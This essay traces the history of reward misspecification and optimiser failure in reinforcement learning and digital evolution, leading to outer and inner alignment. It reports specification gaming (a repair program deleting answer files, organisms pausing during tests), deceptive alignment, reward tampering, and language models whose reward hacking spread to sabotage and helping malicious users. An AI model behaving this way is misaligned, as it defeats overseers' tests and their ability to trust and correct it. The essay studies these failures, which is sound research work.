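| Crossing a square, 1995 | Low total cost | Cost estimates diverged | Function approximation | True costs from a table | Training on simulated runs to the goal |
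| Bicycle, 1998 | Riding closer to the goal | Rode in circles | The reward | Circling earned a net reward | Potential-based rewards, a year later |
| Soccer player, reported in 1999 | Touching the ball | Vibrated beside the ball | The added reward | A second-hand report | None reported |
| Helicopter, 2003 | Holding position and heading | No reasonable controller at first | Noise in the estimated returns | The same reward worked with less noise | Reusing the same random numbers |
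| Hungry and thirsty creature, 2009 | Steps without hunger | Ate less than it could have | A limited learner | A search through 3,240 rewards | A small penalty for thirst |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2015 | The game's score | Scored 0 | Sparse reward | Later programs scored highly | Starting attempts partway through the game |
| Racing boat, 2016 | The game's score | Circled in a lagoon | A misspecified reward | It outscored human players by 20% | Three proposals, no reported test |
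| Toy brick, 2017 | Raising a point on the brick | Tipped the brick over | The wrong reference point | An error in the formula | Correcting the formula |
| Simulated runner, 2018 | Speed | Wriggled along on its back | A local optimum, as a best guess | A video | None reported |

### Help for a weak optimiser

In three of the four cases where researchers blamed the reward, designers had added the faulty part of the reward to make learning easier, and the learner collected it without finishing the task.

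The boat is the exception, because OpenAI used the game's own score and added nothing to help the learner.

Added rewards sometimes helped. The foraging robots learned more with them, and the creature ate more once its reward included a penalty for thirst. Researchers also sometimes responded to an optimiser failure without changing the reward. Boyan and Moore changed the training procedure, and Ng's helicopter team changed how it estimated returns.

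In evolutionary computation, the field that includes genetic programming, the fitness function decides which candidates breed. Many such functions went wrong even though nobody had added anything to help the search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Karl Sims's attempt, published in 1994, to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, because speed seemed an obvious measure of walking. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he began to measure.

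GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, had an equally simple fitness function, the number of tests a repaired program passed. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

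Researchers usually discovered that a reward was wrong by watching a policy that scored well. Peter Krcah, who bred simulated creatures to jump, first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, and from the scores alone Krcah would have recorded these creatures as his best jumpers. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled over so that the foot of the pole swung into the air.

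Showing that the optimiser failed requires the opposite evidence, that some other policy can score higher than the one it found. That evidence is missing for the runner on its back.

### Bugs, curses and deceptive problems

Researchers in different fields had different names for these failures. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell wrote of well-known "bugs" in reward shaping. The word suited their approach, since they assumed the original reward was correct and looked for errors in what the designer added to it.

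Roboticists treated the reward as one difficulty among several. In 2013, Kober and colleagues listed four "curses" of robot learning: the number of dimensions, the cost of real-world trials, inaccurate models and "goal specification", which they called an often underestimated problem. They used goal specification to cover both the table tennis robot, which gets too little reward to learn from, and the ball-bouncing robot, which is rewarded for the wrong thing.

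Grouping reward misspecification with optimiser failure makes sense for an engineer who has to write one reward function that avoids both. In a game where a robot must swing a ball on a string into a cup, the natural reward is 1 if the ball is in the cup and 0 otherwise. Kober and colleagues needed a less intuitive reward, based on distance and direction, to make the task learnable. They describe a trade-off between a simple reward and a simple learning problem. But when a robot fails, a designer who calls both problems "goal specification" still has to find out which one caused the failure.

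In evolutionary computation, the older terms mostly described failures of the search. Premature convergence means that the candidates become nearly identical before any of them is good, so breeding them produces little that is new. David Goldberg named another difficulty, deception, in *Simple Genetic Algorithms and the Minimal, Deceptive Problem* (1987). A problem is deceptive if parts that score well on average lead the search away from the best solution.

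Suppose a program breeds two-digit strings with these scores:

| String | Score |
|---|---|
| 11 | 10 |
| 00 | 9 |
| 01 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 |

The best string starts with 1, but strings that start with 0 have an average fitness of 8.5, while those that start with 1 average 5.5, so selection at first favours the wrong digit. The fitness function still gives the right answer the highest score, so this is an optimiser failure, like that of the robot pressed against the glass wall, although the word "deceptive" seems to imply that the function is at fault.

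By 2018, researchers also had a name for the other failure. Lehman and colleagues group some of their stories under "misspecified fitness functions", close to the wording OpenAI had used for the boat's reward two years earlier, and put candidates that exploit faults in a simulator in a separate group. In 1997, for example, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The evolved controllers soon got almost perfect scores by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero.

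### Reward the end, not the means

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998) warned about shaping in the same year that the bicycle rode in circles. It advises designers to reward what they want the learner to achieve, not how they think it should achieve it. A chess program, for instance, should earn reward for winning and not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. In a reader's notes on the example, *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, the rewards are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

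Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.3 for each captured pawn. A program that takes all eight pawns and then loses receives 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, while one that wins quickly without a capture receives 1.

The textbook's advice prevents the fault but doesn't help the optimiser learn. The foraging robots were rewarded only for deliveries, much as the textbook recommends, and they learned very little from that reward in fifteen minutes. Sutton and Barto suggested putting prior knowledge into the initial policy or the initial value estimates instead. Wiewiora showed that potentials have the same effect as initial values when the values are stored in a table, so a designer who uses potentials is in effect following that suggestion.

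The rule also assumes that the designer can tell the end from the means, which OpenAI did not manage with the boat's score.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the wider problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. One of his examples was a machine that learns strategy from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while destroying everything the country cares about.

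The boat also won on points, but OpenAI could stop it at any time. The designers of the bicycle and the brick-stacking arm had control too, since they worked in simulation and could change a formula and train again. That is probably one reason such faults seemed to be bugs rather than instances of Wiener's problem.

### Which failures became papers

Researchers soon published counterexamples and theorems about divergence, including Baird's counterexample with a shared parameter and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's convergence proof. They wrote much less about many of the wrong rewards. The vibrating soccer player appeared in print because Andre and Teller had told Ng and colleagues about it. Randløv and Alstrøm described their circling bicycle in a brief remark, as Popov and colleagues did with the tipped brick. The simulated hand that threw its hammer at the nail is known only from a story that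 Irpan heard from others.

The survey by Kober and colleagues has the same imbalance. They cite three papers for the claim that learning with function approximation is often unstable, but none for the claim that learning algorithms are "notorious" for exploiting rewards in unforeseen ways, although they give the example of the ball on the racket. Roboticists evidently regarded such exploits as common knowledge by 2013.

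Some cases do not fit a division between published optimiser failures and unpublished reward failures. The bicycle's faulty reward led to a theorem within a year, and OpenAI devoted a blog post to the boat. Among the optimiser failures, Gordon described chattering in an internal report, and the runner on its back appeared in a blog post with a best guess at the cause.

A better predictor is whether a failure could be stated without its original task. The two-state example of divergence needs only a formula, an update rule and a discount factor, so anyone can check it by hand. A bonus that a learner can collect again on every lap can occur in many tasks, and Ng and colleagues could prove a result that covers them all. The other two failures were tied to their tasks, since the error in the reference point concerned one toy brick and the runner's local optimum depended on how one simulated body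 falls over.

Wrong rewards are also harder to describe in general terms because designers usually don't write down their objective. Boyan and Moore could compare their estimates with the true costs, but a researcher who wants to prove that a reward is wrong first has to write down the intended objective, as Pan and colleagues later did.

Lehman and colleagues suggest two reasons why researchers might not publish such cases. An exploit spoils the intended experiment, so researchers treat it as an obstacle, fix it and carry on. Surprise is also subjective and fits badly with the objective tone of a scientific paper. Their request for stories drew 90 submissions, which supports the claim that many researchers had cases to report but doesn't show which of these reasons had kept them from publishing.

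Researchers might also have little to write about when a problem is easy to fix. In one of the 32 published stories, researchers evolved neural networks that had to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so the best networks ignored what they were offered and reversed their last choice. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

Other repairs were much harder. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy faster, so he tested every mutant separately and removed the faster ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the unchanging test inputs and stop copying during the test. When he varied the inputs, they evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so a mutant that did them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking each family line in the main population and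 removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

A similar problem ended William Punch's collaboration with a group of physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the search found another impossible arrangement, and they withdrew. Easy repairs can therefore explain only part of why such cases went unreported.

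### Ninety submissions and a spreadsheet

Lehman and colleagues gathered the stories by writing to mailing lists on digital evolution. From 90 submissions, they chose 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They made the contributors co-authors, so the paper gives first-hand accounts of stories that had until then circulated at conferences.

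Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began a broader list in April 2018, using existing collections and adding examples that readers submitted through a form. It covers specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An undated copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries.

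Only three of the 62 date from before 2010 and are labelled or described as reinforcement learning. They are the bicycle, the soccer player and a Lego robot from 2004. The robot could turn left, turn right or go forward, and earned reward for staying on a track. It learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track round a curve.

By contrast, 38 entries have a date of 2015 or later. Far more people were training such programs by then, and videos were easy to share, so this does not show that rewards became worse. Some dates also record when somebody wrote a story down rather than when it happened. The list gives 2018 for a tic-tac-toe program that made its opponents crash by moving so far away that they ran out of memory storing the board. According to Lehman and colleagues, this happened in a university course in 1997.

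The two collections are not independent evidence either, because 14 of the 62 entries in the specification gaming list come from Lehman and colleagues' 2018 collection of anecdotes. They also classify some stories differently. For example, the 2018 collection treats Feldt's aircraft brake as a simulator fault, while the list treats it as specification gaming.

Neither collection can show how often rewards fail, because nobody knows how many projects the failures came from. The rate would be about 6% if 62 failures came from 1,000 projects, but about 0.06% if they came from 100,000. Unreported failures would raise either figure by an unknown amount.

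The collections can't show whether wrong rewards are more common than optimiser failures either. Krakovna's list includes only behaviour that clearly exploits the objective, so it leaves out merely poor solutions, such as a robot that never finds its reward. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended and the actual fitness function is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. Irpan thinks exploits are much rarer than policies stuck in local optima. Both could be right, because researchers are seldom surprised when a program fails to learn.

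To estimate a failure rate, a researcher has to choose the projects before knowing whether they failed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* came closer to this by starting with published papers. Its abstract reports "near-universal flaws", but this result concerns how the rewards were written, not how many policies exploited them.

### How the bicycle story changed

Some of the stories have also changed in retelling. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of slides for a course at Brown University, uses a bicycle example to illustrate shaping that fails. The slide does not name the original experiment, and the reward in its example is different.

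| Version | Added reward | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Randløv and Alstrøm | Riding closer to the goal | Circles around the starting point |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | Staying upright and riding closer to the goal | Circles around the goal |
| Parr | Staying upright | Circles, if turning towards the goal is risky |

Parr may have changed the example for teaching, and a reward for balancing could cause this behaviour. But a penalty for riding away from the goal would not fix this version, though it would have stopped the original bicycle from gaining reward by riding in circles.

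Suppose Parr's bicycle earns 1 for each second upright and 100 for reaching the goal, which ends the ride. Without discounting, a direct ride of one minute earns 160 and three minutes of circling earn 180. Adding a reward for riding closer to the goal and an equal penalty for riding away would cancel out over a full lap, so circling would still earn 180. Parr suggests adjusting the relative size of the rewards and warns that this is tricky in practice.

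In the list's version, the bicycle circles the goal instead of the starting point, which undermines the explanation. A bicycle that circles the goal at a constant distance never gets closer, so it earns nothing for progress. It could still earn the reward for staying upright, but then the missing penalty for riding away would not explain the circling.

The list also credits the soccer player to Ng and colleagues and describes the fault as reward shaping. If the player instead came from Andre and Teller's work, which used genetic programming, only two of the 62 entries describe reinforcement learning from before 2010.

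## From two kinds of bug to outer and inner alignment

Engineers mostly fixed wrong rewards and weak optimisers one project at a time. In the 2010s, researchers worried about far more capable AI systems began grouping such failures into general categories, and the terms outer and inner alignment appeared in 2019. Outer alignment largely overlaps with reward specification. Inner alignment differs from successful optimisation, though the two are easy to confuse. A system can earn nearly all the reward available in training and still have learned to pursue the wrong thing.

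### Accidents sorted by where they began

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014), Daniel Dewey argued that designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult as learning systems become more general and autonomous.

Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents by where the process of building a system had gone wrong, and illustrated the categories with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

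| What went wrong | Research problems | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The designer wrote the wrong objective | Side effects, reward hacking | Knocks over a vase to save time, or covers a mess so that it can't see it |
| The designer can judge the results, but only occasionally | Scalable oversight | Throws out a stray phone because nobody checks each item |
| The objective is right, but the data are poor or the model is too simple | Safe exploration, distributional shift | Puts a wet mop in a socket, or uses office methods in a factory |

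"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an objective as wrong if maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Likewise, the reward term of the two-part shortfall is the part that would remain even if learning were perfect.

Amodei and colleagues have no separate category for optimiser failure. They were interested in harmful accidents, and a robot that never learns to clean is usually just useless. Their category of scalable oversight, however, resembles the problem of sparse rewards. Matarić's foraging robots received few rewards because they seldom delivered a puck, while the cleaning robot receives few because a thorough inspection takes a person's time. Amodei and colleagues discuss having the robot learn signals that are easier to obtain, such as visible dirt, and that predict the inspector's verdict. These signals would serve the same purpose as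 Matarić's progress estimators and could go wrong in the same way.

Amodei and colleagues also argued that wrong rewards have general causes, rather than each being one designer's mistake. These causes include sensors that show only part of the task, and measures that stop tracking success once a system optimises them. A cleaning robot may normally use more bleach when it cleans more, but a robot that earns reward for using bleach can pour it down the drain. The bicycle's reward had a similar weakness, since riding closer to the goal normally goes with reaching it. Amodei and colleagues accepted that designers of simple systems can often correct such faults during development without much harm.

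They wrote that there was less prior work on wrong objectives than on exploration or distributional shift. Their 170 references include Ng and Russell's paper on inferring rewards and experiments with evolved circuits, one of which was supposed to keep time but became a radio that picked up a nearby computer. The list omits the bicycle paper and the theorem on potentials. Earlier work on wrong rewards may have looked scarcer than it was because engineers had published some of it under the name of shaping.

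### A reward written for a different place

A reward that suits the world its designer had in mind may be wrong elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They started from the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues (also citing Sorg and colleagues), in which a designer picks a reward to suit a limited learner. They reversed the roles, so the designer is the one with limits and may write down the wrong reward.

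Their example is a robot that must reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. Its designer tests it where there is no lava and leaves lava out of the reward. When the robot later meets lava, it should treat the written reward as evidence of what she wanted. If w* is the true reward and w̃ the one she wrote, the method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{expected true return in the training world}\big)$$

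where the return is that of a robot following w̃, and β measures how reliable the designer is. She is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the world she tested. Using Bayes' rule, the robot works backwards from the reward she wrote to the rewards she might have meant.

Two rewards that differ only in their treatment of lava lead to the same behaviour in a world without lava, so the written reward is no evidence of how lava should be treated. Suppose the robot therefore gives equal probability to a penalty of 0 and a penalty of 10 for crossing lava. The straight route takes four steps and crosses lava, the detour takes eight steps and avoids it, and each step carries a penalty of 1. A robot that takes the written reward literally calculates total penalties of 4 and 8 and drives into the lava. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, 14 and 8, and takes the detour.

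In simulated worlds of this kind, robots that combined the inference with cautious planning did much better than robots that took the reward literally. This worked even when the designer had given the robot no separate category for lava. However, a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar ground that is harmless.

### A score the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by DeepMind's Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), presents nine small environments that illustrate eight safety problems. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent learns from, and a performance function R*, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers want, including safety. An environment poses a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical but something else makes the task hard.

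Because both functions are explicit, a researcher can calculate both parts of the shortfall exactly. In one environment, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, but a box blocks the direct path. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for the two main routes. The last row adds a hypothetical agent that takes the direct route but wastes two steps.

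| Route | R | R* |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, pushing the box into a corner for good | 45 | 35 |
| Longer, pushing the box aside | 43 | 43 |
| Direct, with two wasted steps | 43 | 33 |

The best policy under R scores 35 on R*, and the best possible score is 43, so the reward term is 8. The clumsy agent loses another 2, which is the optimiser term. The clumsy and careful agents have the same visible return, so nobody could distinguish them using R alone.

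Leike and colleagues also rebuilt OpenAI's boat race as a small track. Entering an arrow tile in the right direction earns a reward of 3, and an agent can collect this repeatedly by stepping back and forth on one tile. They cite the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell and note that the reward is not a difference of potentials. In this version, stepping back and forth earns as much as racing, whereas the original boat earned more by circling. Both policies are therefore optimal, and the reward term could be zero or large depending on which one counts as π_R. Both algorithms they trained learned to step back and forth.

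Leike and colleagues had to reduce optimiser failure before they could study wrong rewards. They tuned the algorithms' settings considerably, trained each algorithm with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. They needed these steps to get deep learning algorithms to maximise a visible reward, even on grids of at most ten by ten cells.

Their robustness problems include different kinds of failure. In one environment, an agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5, after which it moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. An agent called Rainbow drank the whisky when it used the Q-learning update but avoided it when it used Sarsa. The reward was the same, so the learning rule was at fault, as in the cases of the 1990s. In another environment, agents learned to cross a bridge past a lake of lava but failed when the test moved the bridge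 by one cell. The two algorithms averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 in the test. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into one wall for the whole test.

Leike and colleagues suggested prioritising specification problems because robustness problems tend to correct themselves. An agent earns more reward by becoming more robust, but a faulty reward gives it no reason to correct the fault. This argument works best while the agent is still learning from its reward, because a policy that fails in a new environment after training has stopped receives no correction.

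Whether a problem counts as one of specification or robustness also depends on how researchers define R*. Leike and colleagues treated the whisky environment as a robustness problem, with R and R* identical. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* subtracts the whisky's bonus of 5 from R*, so the two functions differ and the same environment is a specification problem under the 2017 definition.

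### Wishes, blueprints and behaviour

A DeepMind blog post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues (2018) kept the categories of specification and robustness and added assurance, which covers understanding and controlling a running system. According to MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*, the post also distinguished three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the objective they optimise, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves.

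*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates a specification problem with a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt. The robot may puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. This behaviour fits the design but not the designer's wish. If the robot got stuck under a chair instead, its behaviour wouldn't fit the design either. Reward misspecification occurs in the step from wish to design. The step from design to behaviour covers all other failures, including an optimiser that diverges, an inaccurate simulator, and a policy that stops working in a new place.

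In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar division. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants (the "What?"), and a reinforcement learning algorithm learns how to achieve it (the "How?"). They also described a reward-result gap, the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's behaviour.

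Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's reward model gives 1 for every clean room, but the robot cleans only rooms with the lights on. An observer watching it might infer a reward of 1 for every clean, lit room. The gap is the difference between these two rewards, and it is the same whether the robot has learned to care about light or merely cannot see in the dark.

Of these safety papers, the reward modelling paper draws on the widest range of earlier work described here. It cites the theorem on potentials, Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, Irpan's essay, OpenAI's boat, the stories about digital evolution and Wiener's 1960 warning. It also suggests that a user with some idea of how to do the task could add shaping to the reward.

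But it also claims that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. That is true if the agent has adopted the reward as its goal, and a paper published seven months later was about what happens if it hasn't.

### Two objectives in one system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered learned programs that are themselves optimisers. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They call the learning algorithm, which searches for good network parameters, the base optimiser. Its objective is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser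 (from the Greek for "below") and its objective, which no programmer wrote, the mesa-objective.

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the policy it follows. The second equation assumes, for simplicity, that the network finds the best policy for its own objective. The base optimiser in the first equation scores only the resulting policy, so it can't distinguish two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training.

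Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would both earn 1 every time. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first agent would still earn 1, but the second would go to the chair. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the reward in training but not in general.

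The outer alignment problem, which Hubinger and colleagues call "the traditional problem", is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe inner misalignment as one kind of reward-result gap, so it is only one of the ways a system's behaviour can depart from its design. Optimiser failure is another, which makes the two easy to confuse.

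In one case, they imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and it stops once it learns that the dirt still exists. Its mistake had hidden a bad objective, just as the clumsy robot's mistakes at the door hid a bad reward, and in both cases greater competence makes the result worse.

They also describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser understands the base objective and pursues it during training only to avoid modification. Nobody could detect this from the training return. Hubinger and colleagues report no experiment and call the work speculative. Their 35 references do not include the work on the bicycle, the theorem on potentials or the helicopter. The closest link to the reward designers is a 2016 paper on inverse reinforcement learning by Kareem Amin and Satinder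 Singh. Singh had helped to formulate the optimal reward problem. Hubinger and colleagues knew the older problem mainly through other safety papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the paper on reward modelling.

### Where the old and new terms meet

Reward misspecification and outer misalignment mean nearly the same thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats goal misspecification as another name for a failure of outer alignment. The main difference is that outer misalignment, the newer term, also covers objectives outside reinforcement learning, such as the error that an image classifier minimises.

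A learner whose optimiser has failed earns a low return under its reward during training, as the foraging robots did. With inner misalignment, a pseudo-aligned system can earn a high return during training and fail only later, even while it remains good at planning and moving. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a further distinction between capability misgeneralisation, in which a system becomes incompetent in new situations, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal.

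| Failure | Return in training | What happens later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification, or outer misalignment | High | The system goes on earning reward and failing the designer | Racing boat |
| Optimiser failure | Low | The system does the task badly | Foraging robots |
| Capability misgeneralisation | High | The system blunders in new situations | Gridworld agents after the bridge moved |
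| Goal misgeneralisation | High | The system competently does something else | CoinRun agent, described below |

The distinction affects how to repair the agent. Suppose an agent plans with a model of its surroundings and has learned to seek red things. With a poor model, it reaches the red chair in half of the mazes and wanders in the rest. With a better model, it reaches the chair every time. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that improvements of this kind, which normally help a system in new situations, can be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

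### CoinRun under the helicopter test

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was worth 10 and nothing else earned any reward. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, agents could miss it and carry on to the end of the level.

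Lack of training probably doesn't explain the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) followed the same approach with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, and describes the result as goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reproduced the failure. When the coin was in the middle of a level, the agent typically ignored it and reached the end.

Ng's helicopter test first checks whether a system does well in simulation but badly outside it, then compares the system's return with an expert's. The figures below are invented and show the test applied to a person and two agents. One agent, the seeker, has learned to go to the end of the level, while the other, the blunderer, acts incoherently whenever the coin is somewhere new.

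| | Average reward, coin at the end | Average reward, coin moved | Levels out of 100 in which it reaches the end, coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 9.5 | 9.5 | not measured |
| Seeker | 9.5 | 3 | 95 |
| Blunderer | 9.5 | 3 | 30 |

If the team tests only on the original levels, all three earn 9.5 and collect the coin equally often, so the team sees no failure for the test to diagnose.

Once the coin moves, the test detects a problem. Both agents do well in the training levels and badly in the new ones, which under the first rule points to the simulator. That diagnosis is useful if "simulator" includes the choice of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the failure became less likely when the coin was placed randomly more often during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was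 enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the test. But the game worked the same way throughout, so an engineer who took the diagnosis literally and looked for errors in its physics would find none.

In the new CoinRun levels, the person collects more coins than the agent and earns 9.5 to its 3. The reward ranks the better player higher, so the comparison of returns correctly shows that the reward is not at fault. In the lava example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, by contrast, a person who drives round the lava earns less under the written reward than a robot that drives through it, so the same test would show that the reward is at fault.

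If the team skips the check on the simulator, as Ng did in his later guide, the same comparison will lead it to conclude that the learning algorithm is at fault. The team might then train for longer or use a stronger optimiser on the original levels. Neither is likely to help, because the agent already earns as much reward as the person on those levels and is never rewarded there for preferring the coin to the wall.

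The test also gives the same result for the seeker and the blunderer. The last column distinguishes them, but it measures success at a goal that nobody wrote down, and a team would think to count arrivals at the end only if it suspected what the agent had learned. The agent's goal might be to reach the wall or just to move right, and telling these apart would take further levels. Diagnosing a misgeneralised goal therefore requires guessing what the goal is, as well as making Ng's comparison of who earns more under a known reward.

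Both terms of the shortfall are close to zero on the training levels. On the new levels, the loss counts towards the optimiser term if π_R collects the coin wherever it lies. But going to the wall is also an optimal policy for the training levels, and if π_R is that policy, the loss counts towards the reward term, even though the reward is unchanged.

### Disputes about the line

One could argue that the reward in CoinRun was not really correct and that the failure was an incomplete specification, because the designers chose both the levels and the reward, and together these left open whether the coin or the wall mattered. *Goal Misgeneralization*, whose subtitle says that correct specifications "aren't enough for correct goals", counts a specification as correct if the reward itself is right. The choice is partly one of wording, but keeping the levels separate from the reward helps the designer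 see which of the two to change.

Even perfect information in the training levels might not determine what a system learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent whose reward depends on whether a lamp is on. The only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which lights it ten seconds later. An agent whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp would both press as often as possible. The data show that the light is what matters, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But the learning algorithm selects for behaviour, and both agents behave the same way.

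Researchers also dispute how much the CoinRun result shows about inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues defined the inner problem for systems that search through plans internally. The CoinRun results describe behaviour, and an agent could run to the right out of habit without any search. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* does not require internal search. It uses a broader idea of internally represented goals, which a system may have learned without an explicit reward model or planner. Goal misgeneralisation is easier to demonstrate than inner misalignment in the strict sense, but it is weaker evidence about what is inside the network.

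A more basic objection is that a designer may not need to solve either problem as stated. Splitting alignment into two parts suggests writing an objective that captures everything the designer wants and then making the system adopt it exactly. But a reward is also a tool for shaping behaviour, and it can do that without describing what the designer wants. Sorg and colleagues had treated the designer's goals and the agent's as separate for this reason. The best reward for their worm-hunting bird was a failure of outer alignment by the 2019 definitions, because it mostly rewarded variety.

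The split is still useful despite this example. Sorg and colleagues could run the bird many times and count the worms, so they knew that the odd reward worked for that bird in those corridors. A designer who can't test a system in the situations that matter can't check a reward this way, and a reward that works because of a learner's weaknesses may stop working when the learner improves. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that if a system could be kept from becoming an optimiser, an imperfect objective might be safe in more situations, since the system might not push it to extremes.

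### When a wrong reward changes what a model learns

Researchers now run language models through DeepMind's old environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports both scores, averaged over five seeds.

| Environment | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Box blocking the path | 32.32 | 22.82 |
| Absent supervisor | 25.80 | 12.30 |

In the box environment, the largest hidden penalty is 10, and the average was 9.5. Assuming the penalties were the same as in the original version, the box ended up in a corner in at least 90% of attempts.

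In the supervisor test, the model may have taken the short path over a penalised tile whether or not the supervisor was there, rather than only when unsupervised. In the original version, the agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile, but it doesn't see this penalty when the supervisor is absent, which happens in half of all attempts. The gap of 13.5 between the scores would then mean that the agent crossed the tile in about 90% of the unsupervised attempts. If the short path takes five steps and the safe one eight, an agent that crossed only when unsupervised would average 43.5 in visible reward, and one that always crossed would average 30. The reported 25.80 is closer to the second figure.

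These scores show a model earning reward at the expense of the hidden objective, but do not show whether a wrong reward also changes how a model behaves elsewhere. Such a change would connect the outer problem to the inner one.

The categories already overlap in the case of reward tampering, where a system interferes with whatever computes its reward, for example by altering a game's score counter. Amodei and colleagues listed this under reward hacking, which they attributed to a wrong objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* classes it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a system earns reward for winning games and has no access to the counter during training. A goal of winning and a goal of getting a high score then lead to the same behaviour. If the system later gains access and changes the score, researchers can attribute the failure either to a reward that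 depended on a counter or to the goal the system learned. The same ambiguity arises whenever the reward and the learned goal are both slightly wrong, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that both failures can occur in one system.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a stronger connection. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training environments where cheating could earn reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in other settings, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

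The reward for the programming tasks was misspecified because solutions that only appeared to work could earn it, a fault that an engineer of the 1990s would have recognised. The later sabotage earned no reward, but the model had generalised to it from being rewarded for cheating. When MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented the cheating, the wider misbehaviour did not develop, so correcting an outer failure also prevented something much closer to an inner one.

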